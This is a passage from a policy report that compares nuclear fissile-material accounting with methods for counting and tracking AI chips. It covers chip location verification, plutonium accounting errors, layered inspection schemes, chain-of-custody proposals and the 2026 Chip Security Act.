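The missing capacity may not have been hidden. Companies may announce a record-breaking system to impress investors, but they have little reason to publicise an ordinary one. The database also excluded any system with less than 1 per cent of the leading system's performance, so a company could own many chips in smaller clusters without appearing in it.

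Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in the database and China 15 per cent. They think the overall distribution is broadly representative, and they may be right. But the database contains many of Meta's systems and hardly any of Google's, so its national shares depend partly on which companies announce their systems.

Publishing evidence can also make it unavailable later. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had later removed information or replaced it with malware.

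More recent lists have not solved the problem. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, whose data run to October 2026, has exact counts only for national supercomputers. Its figures for large companies and state-backed projects are estimates or announced plans.

Chips could also report roughly where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 750 kilometres away.

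Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But a poor connection might cause a slow reply, and a chip in a crate cannot reply at all. The method would have confirmed the location of Megaspeed's working chips, but inspectors would still have had to look for the others.

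### Lost plutonium and old errors

Estimating holdings from past output also requires subtracting losses, and estimates of plutonium losses can change decades later. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* reports that the US government estimated in 1996 that 3.4 tons of its plutonium had gone into waste, while more recent assessments give 12.7 tons. This increase is larger than the one between the government's two declarations, probably because the totals do not cover exactly the same waste.

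On these figures, the estimate of plutonium in waste rose by 9.3 tons, almost four times the American inventory difference. The waste is now estimated to contain more than a tenth of all the plutonium the country produced. An analyst who still used the 1996 figure for losses would overestimate today's usable stock by tons, even if the production total were exactly right.

Plutonium in waste may also be recoverable. Göttsche points out that governments no longer count some recoverable material because they consider it disposed of. Around 2012, near the end of a 17-year project to secure Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, a survey team found plutonium residue in five new areas, some of which held enough for a weapon.

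Old errors still affect estimates of current plutonium holdings because plutonium decays slowly. If 68 per cent of the American inventory difference still dates from before the late 1960s, when computer models of reactors and methods of measuring plutonium were less accurate, about 1.6 of the current 2.4 tons is more than half a century old. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so if the 1.6 tons exists, radioactive decay has removed less than 3 kilograms of it in 60 years.

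The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, so new production no longer makes the old error a smaller part of the total. Better records since 1970 have prevented many new errors but cannot correct the earlier measurements.

### How growth reduces the importance of old chips

The evidence that AI chips last three to six years is limited, partly because owners retire working chips when newer ones become more profitable. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023 but will retire none in 2026, because demand for older models is still strong. A retired chip may also be sold rather than shredded, in which case it moves to another owner's stock and still counts toward the total.

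Uncertainty about chip lifetimes has mattered little so far because sales have grown so fast. Suppose that the computing capacity sold each year is 3.3 times the amount sold the year before. This is slightly faster than Nvidia's growth in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that it shipped almost three times as much capacity as in 2024. If that growth has lasted for many years, the cumulative total also grows 3.3-fold a year. A year ago it was 1 ÷ 3.3, or 30 per cent, of what it is now, so 30 per cent of today's total is more than a year old. More generally, if g is the annual growth factor:

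**share of capacity more than n years old = 1 ÷ gⁿ**

For two years, this gives 1 ÷ 3.3², or 9 per cent, and for three years, 1 ÷ 3.3³, or 3 per cent. The table shows how the shares change if growth slows and stays at the lower rate for many years.

| Annual growth in capacity sold | More than 1 year old | More than 2 years old | More than 3 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
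| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

When chip sales grow quickly, even large errors about old chips have little effect on the estimated total. With 3.3-fold growth a year, a 20 per cent error in all sales from more than three years ago would change the cumulative total by less than 1 per cent. Ignoring retirements would also introduce little error. If every chip stopped working after exactly three years, the cumulative total would overstate the working stock by only 3 per cent. With 1.5-fold growth, the overstatement would be 42 per cent, and analysts would need to measure how long chips last.

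If capacity sold kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a government that started keeping good chip records today would have most of the world's capacity on record within about a year.

But the same growth makes each new gap in the records larger. With 3.3-fold annual growth, about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have been sold that year. If investigators could not trace 3 per cent of each year's sales, they would lose track of about 420,000 H100-equivalents from 2025, 1.4 million from 2026 and 4.6 million from 2027. The untraced capacity from 2025 would be about four times the size of the largest AI data centre of September 2024, and that from 2027 would be about 46 times its size.

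If reports arrived three months late, the register would also omit 26 per cent of all the capacity ever sold. Chips can spend much of that time with server makers and distributors, after Nvidia has recorded the sale but before the final owner receives them.

How much this matters depends on what governments want to detect. If they are looking for a secret project that could match the leading companies, the computing capacity it would need has been growing at least as fast as the gap, since the largest AI data centre grew about 3.6-fold a year between September 2024 and March 2026. If they are worried about a particular dangerous ability that needs a fixed amount of computing capacity, investigators would have to cut the untraced share from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent in the second year and 0.3 per cent in the third just to stop each year's gap from growing.

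## Nuclear accounting practices tested on chips

A government that wants to account for AI chips could borrow several practices from nuclear accounting. Each practice worked under particular conditions, such as waste that stayed on site or a state that agreed to open its files, and only some of those conditions hold for chips.

### Keeping the original records

When the IAEA examined South Africa's nuclear records in 1992 and 1993, one major gap was the amount of uranium-235 in the enrichment waste, or tails. Analysts estimate the uranium-235 in an enrichment plant's product by subtracting the amount in the tails from the amount in the feed, so an error in the tails figure causes an equal error in the product estimate. If a plant recorded 1,000 tons of tails as 0.25 per cent uranium-235 when the true figure was 0.20 per cent, its product would contain 500 kilograms more uranium-235 than the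 records implied.

Göttsche gives South Africa's uncertainty as 526 kilograms in either direction, a 95 per cent range, which equals 21 significant quantities. South Africa put the actual discrepancy at less than a fifth of that, which could still have been as much as four significant quantities. Inspectors could close the account by remeasuring the waste because it was still there, and because South Africa had given up its weapons and had good reason to prove it. South Africa also showed the inspectors its records of the HEU parts in its weapons. Comparing these with the material accounts gave the inspectors more confidence that no other warheads existed.

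Chip companies keep much better records than nuclear plants did in the 1950s, but nobody can remeasure a shredded chip. American export rules also require companies to keep records for only five years, so a company that exported an H100 in early 2023 could discard its record in early 2028.

A government that may one day want to count AI chips could ask foundries, memory makers and packagers to preserve their identifier lists, yield data and scrap records now, without handing them over. Companies would probably accept this more readily than disclosure, and cryptographic commitments could later show that nobody had altered the files.

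### Combining evidence to find contradictions

The traditional way to check a nuclear account is to compare the written records with the physical stock. Göttsche proposes an "integrated" approach, in which investigators analyse documents, physical measurements and computer simulations together and look for inconsistencies among them.

Göttsche illustrates this with a simulated case. A state declares that it ran a reactor once and made plutonium poorly suited to weapons. It hides an earlier run that made weapons-grade plutonium, and the waste from both runs is mixed in one tank.

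| | Declared run | Hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Time since production | 10 years | 30 years |
| Heat released by each kilogram of fuel | 1.8 megawatt-days | 0.8 megawatt-days |
| Plutonium-239 share of the plutonium | 92% | 96% |
| Share of the mixed waste | 40% | 60% |

The investigators measure five isotopes in the waste, each with an error of 5 per cent. Some of these isotopes decay at different speeds, and others are stable. Europium-154 loses half its atoms in about 9 years and caesium-137 in about 30. Suppose each run originally left the same amount of both. About 27 per cent of the europium and 65 per cent of the caesium would now remain. If all the waste had come from one run, its age would be about 16 years based on the europium and about 19 based on the caesium. Neither fits the declared 10 years, so the declaration must be wrong, but these two isotopes alone could not show what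 really happened.

The full method uses a computer to try many combinations of dates, fuel use and mixing, predict what waste each would produce, and compare the predictions with the measurements. After 40,000 calculations, it correctly reconstructed both runs without using any of the state's declarations. In a second test, the researchers assumed that the declared run had happened roughly as stated. This reduced the uncertainty about the hidden run by 30 to 50 per cent, because the method had less to infer. A partly true declaration can therefore help reveal what it omits. But if the declared part were also false, relying on it could make a wrong answer look more precise.

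Göttsche calls the example very simplified. The waste was simulated, and the investigators knew the reactor's design. They looked for only two runs, whereas a real programme might have had dozens.

The same approach can work for chips if hidden production affects the sources differently. Take the imagined order for 100,000 chips, and suppose the memory maker's books show 880,000 stacks delivered, enough for 110,000 chips. Perhaps 9 per cent of the chips failed in packaging, or perhaps only 5 per cent failed and the designer hid 4,500 working ones. The foundry's books would not show which happened, because both explanations require 220,000 dies. The packager's scrap records or the assembler's receipts could, because failed chips are scrapped while hidden ones have to go somewhere else.

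Investigators already have the kind of data this accounting requires, at least in rough form, but they lack a source other than written records. Companies could agree to falsify both the scrap records and the receipts, whereas a government cannot change the rate at which isotopes decay.

### Watching what producers buy

Procurement records have helped the IAEA test states' explanations. According to Baker, Syria told the agency that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA could check Syria's explanation because there was a separate record of the purchase.

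Chipmaking meets this condition well for now, because it depends on specialised machines and materials from a few foreign suppliers. Baker suggests looking for undeclared purchases by chip factories and perhaps also installing cameras at the most important suppliers. But the same machines and materials can also be used to make phone processors, so tracking purchases is better for finding a secret factory than for counting its AI chips.

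The United States already requires foundries to send quarterly reports about certain chip designers they supply, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). These reports might help officials notice another customer like Sophgo, but they would be less useful against a more convincing front company.

### Checking declared stocks and looking for hidden ones

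Baker found no record of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full IAEA inspection. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Most of the serious attempts to cheat took place at sites inspectors were not visiting, so checking declared material more carefully would not have exposed them.

The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Its ordinary agreements allow special inspections of suspicious sites, but it rarely conducts them. It did not conduct one even after Israel bombed a building in Syria that reportedly contained a reactor. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites.

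Chips would need the same two kinds of inspection, and checking the declared ones may be harder than it looks. US prosecutors allege that the people smuggling Supermicro servers to China set up non-working replicas for inspectors, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Reading a sticker does not test the chip itself in the way that weighing and analysing plutonium tests the material. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and, where the extra effort is justified, having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

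Outsiders looking for undeclared chips would depend on leads from intelligence agencies, as the IAEA has. They might have less evidence to work with, because a data centre does not release distinctive particles as an enrichment plant does. An owner could also divide the chips among many smaller buildings and still use them together, if methods for training AI across several sites keep improving.

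### Assessing a whole state

After missing Iraq's weapons programme, the IAEA moved from checking facilities one by one to assessing each state as a whole. Its analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors find, and other information, including news, trade data and tips from other governments.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools used in these assessments and proposes an AI version of each. It discusses three in detail.

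| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, company announcements, patents and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as computing use and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at each facility | Confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre | Low |

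The open-source database is the easiest to build because it needs nobody's permission. The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day and labels it by country and facility, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the results. A similar database for chips would mostly produce leads. The hardware list would be far more useful for counting chips, but Krawec rates it lowest because no international body has the power to demand it.

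State-by-state assessment also suits chips less well than plutonium. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, has chips in Malaysia and rents capacity to a Chinese company. Analysts who each covered one of these countries might find nothing inconsistent unless they compared files. State-by-state assessment would work better for China's domestic chip industry, where one government could control the factories, buyers and data centres.

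### Baker's system for chip accounts

Baker's 2023 paper combines many of these practices into one hypothetical system. States would report to an international organisation the locations, specifications and identifiers of their advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. They could keep the chips only in approved kinds of places, such as factories, data centres and storage sites. Baker then considers how a state might cheat and proposes checks for each method.

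| Way to hide chips | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Under-report a declared factory's output | Sensors on the machines, records of materials bought, continuous monitoring of the gates |
| Run secret machines inside a declared factory | Inspections, checks of the building's design, purchase records, monitoring of the gates |
| Build a secret factory | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales, inspections of suspected sites |
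| Remove chips from a declared site or shipment | Random checks of listed chips, cameras |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras, or a compulsory storage period that makes the chips obsolete first |
| Use chips in a secret data centre | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales, inspections of suspected sites |

Baker claims that the system has at least five layers of defence against anyone trying to hold many chips in undeclared places. At least two checks cover each way of obtaining hidden chips, at least two more cover each way of storing and using them, and interviews and tips from staff provide the fifth layer.

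The layers are not all independent. If a state built a secret factory to supply a secret data centre, investigators would look for both buildings with satellites, intelligence and suppliers' records. They would have two chances to notice something, but a state that could hide one building from those methods might also hide the other. Inspecting a suspected site is hardly a separate layer, because inspectors need a lead to know where to go.

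Many of the checks also use the same list of chips, so they would all miss any chips a factory left off the list. Sensors on the machines and monitors at the gates might catch the omission, but only at factories inspectors can enter.

Suppose five independent layers each have an even chance of catching a violation. All five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If there were also a one-in-five chance that the state could defeat them all together, perhaps by keeping the whole project on military land with a small, trusted staff, the violation would go unnoticed more than 20 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth or seventh layer of the same kind would hardly help, because the state could defeat it in the same way.

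### Access that a state might refuse

Baker thinks some of the checks would have at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation. These include the sensors on chipmaking machines, the search for extra machines and the random checks of listed chips. They all require access to declared factories or data centres and are not aimed at secret factories, which investigators would have to find from outside.

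Nuclear history gives mixed evidence on whether states would agree to such access. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But Göttsche finds it very hard to imagine nuclear powers allowing short-notice inspections throughout their military sites. A government might well accept inspectors in a commercial data centre but keep them out of one used by its intelligence services. Sensors inside a foundry would also raise fears about trade secrets, even in a country that wasn't hiding any chips.

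A refusal to cooperate can be useful evidence that something is wrong. Syria and Iran both left some of the IAEA's questions unanswered, and an agreement could treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself. But a refusal does not help an analyst estimate how many chips a building contains, which might be 1,000 or 100,000.

One nuclear proposal could reduce this problem. Under "deferred verification", a state declares all its weapon-usable material but keeps some in a closed area that inspectors never enter. They measure this material only as it comes out during disarmament. A similar arrangement might suit military data centres. International inspectors did not measure most military plutonium as nuclear powers built it up, but they could count new chips going into the closed area as well as chips coming out. They would still have to accept the state's figure for chips already inside.

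### Tracking chips from the factory onwards

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about some of the 2023 system's methods. They classify satellite images, searches for hidden data centres, suppliers' information, cameras and checks of building designs as supplements, because each is either very limited in scope or can clearly be evaded. These methods provide much of that system's protection against secret sites.

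Their paper also points out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible cheater will choose the method least likely to fail. Five good checks on declared data centres therefore do little to make up for a weak search for undeclared ones.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, but they cover rules on how people use AI as well as where the chips are. To deal with hidden chips, two of the layers rely partly on chips or servers that block unapproved work. This would make hidden chips useless without revealing how many there were, and many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have had little testing. Three other layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These could start soon, but a state that frightens its employees would weaken at least the first two at once.

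That leaves the chain of custody, a record of who has held each chip from manufacture to destruction, as the most practical basis for a count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and two other proposals agree on the general idea but emphasise different parts of it:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every high-performance AI chip at the factory. Customs officers would check shipments against the register and seize undeclared chips.
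- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, so that companies had a reason to check their customers. Random audits would run from factories to data centres.
- Baker and colleagues would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips throughout their lives, and might exempt people with only a few.

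Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because companies may be able to train AI across many small sites. Tracking avoids the need to decide which buildings look suspicious, and it starts where the supply chain has the fewest companies.

The exemption for small owners could become a serious loophole. If it covered anyone with fewer than 100 chips, a smuggler with 1,000 shell companies could hold 99,000 chips without registering any of them. Officials would need to look for owners who were connected or had bought their chips at the same time.

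A register would also be incomplete at the start, since millions of chips are already in use. Baker and colleagues hope inspectors could trace many of them later, and if sales kept growing quickly, the untraced chips would matter less each year.

The later part of the chain is the hardest to follow. A few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and American officials often need foreign governments' help to see the resellers' records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through this network is not feasible. They rate document checks alone as having low effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide who owns a company. The chain of custody is therefore likely to be strong from the foundry to the first large buyer and much weaker after resale, where most smuggling seems to happen.

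### Methods that work for only one of the two

Isotope measurement of past production is the main nuclear method with no good equivalent for chips. Remeasuring waste also works less well for chips. A bin of failed dies might help check a factory's reported yield, but it would not show how many working chips had left the factory. The statistics that nuclear inspectors use to judge weighing errors are also of little use for counting whole chips.

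Chips allow other checks that are impossible for plutonium from a reactor. An investigator can compare a foundry's deliveries with a designer's purchases, although invoices have the limits described earlier. Working chips can also report their approximate location.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that suits chips unusually well. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time. Staff would have to examine what arrived, because someone could send a replica or move a serial number to a different chip.

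The disruption would be small. One American computing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them, or roughly five chips, each year because of faults. Officials could also lend the owner a substitute. A similar programme would not be possible for plutonium, because posting it to an embassy would create a larger security problem than it solved.

### Laws and pilots in 2026

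Governments have put only a few of these ideas into practice. American export rules require inventory logs from foreign data centres that are pre-approved to import advanced chips, but generally not from other companies. These "validated end users" must also report twice a year. This is close to the IAEA's itemised lists, but it covers only the companies that take part.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would go further by requiring exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering it as part of the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options include inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips.

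These options differ greatly in strength, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is reasonable because an owner who knew the audit date could borrow chips from another site or set up replicas. The text also gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

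In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the proposed tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. It has said publicly that it is developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

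Enforcement would also need money and staff. The US government has requested $450 million for its export-control agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to solve its shortage of resources. They suggest that the agency accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, a system that does not yet exist.

The bill will not produce a full count of AI chips even if Congress passes it. It covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it leaves out those that stay in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' database.
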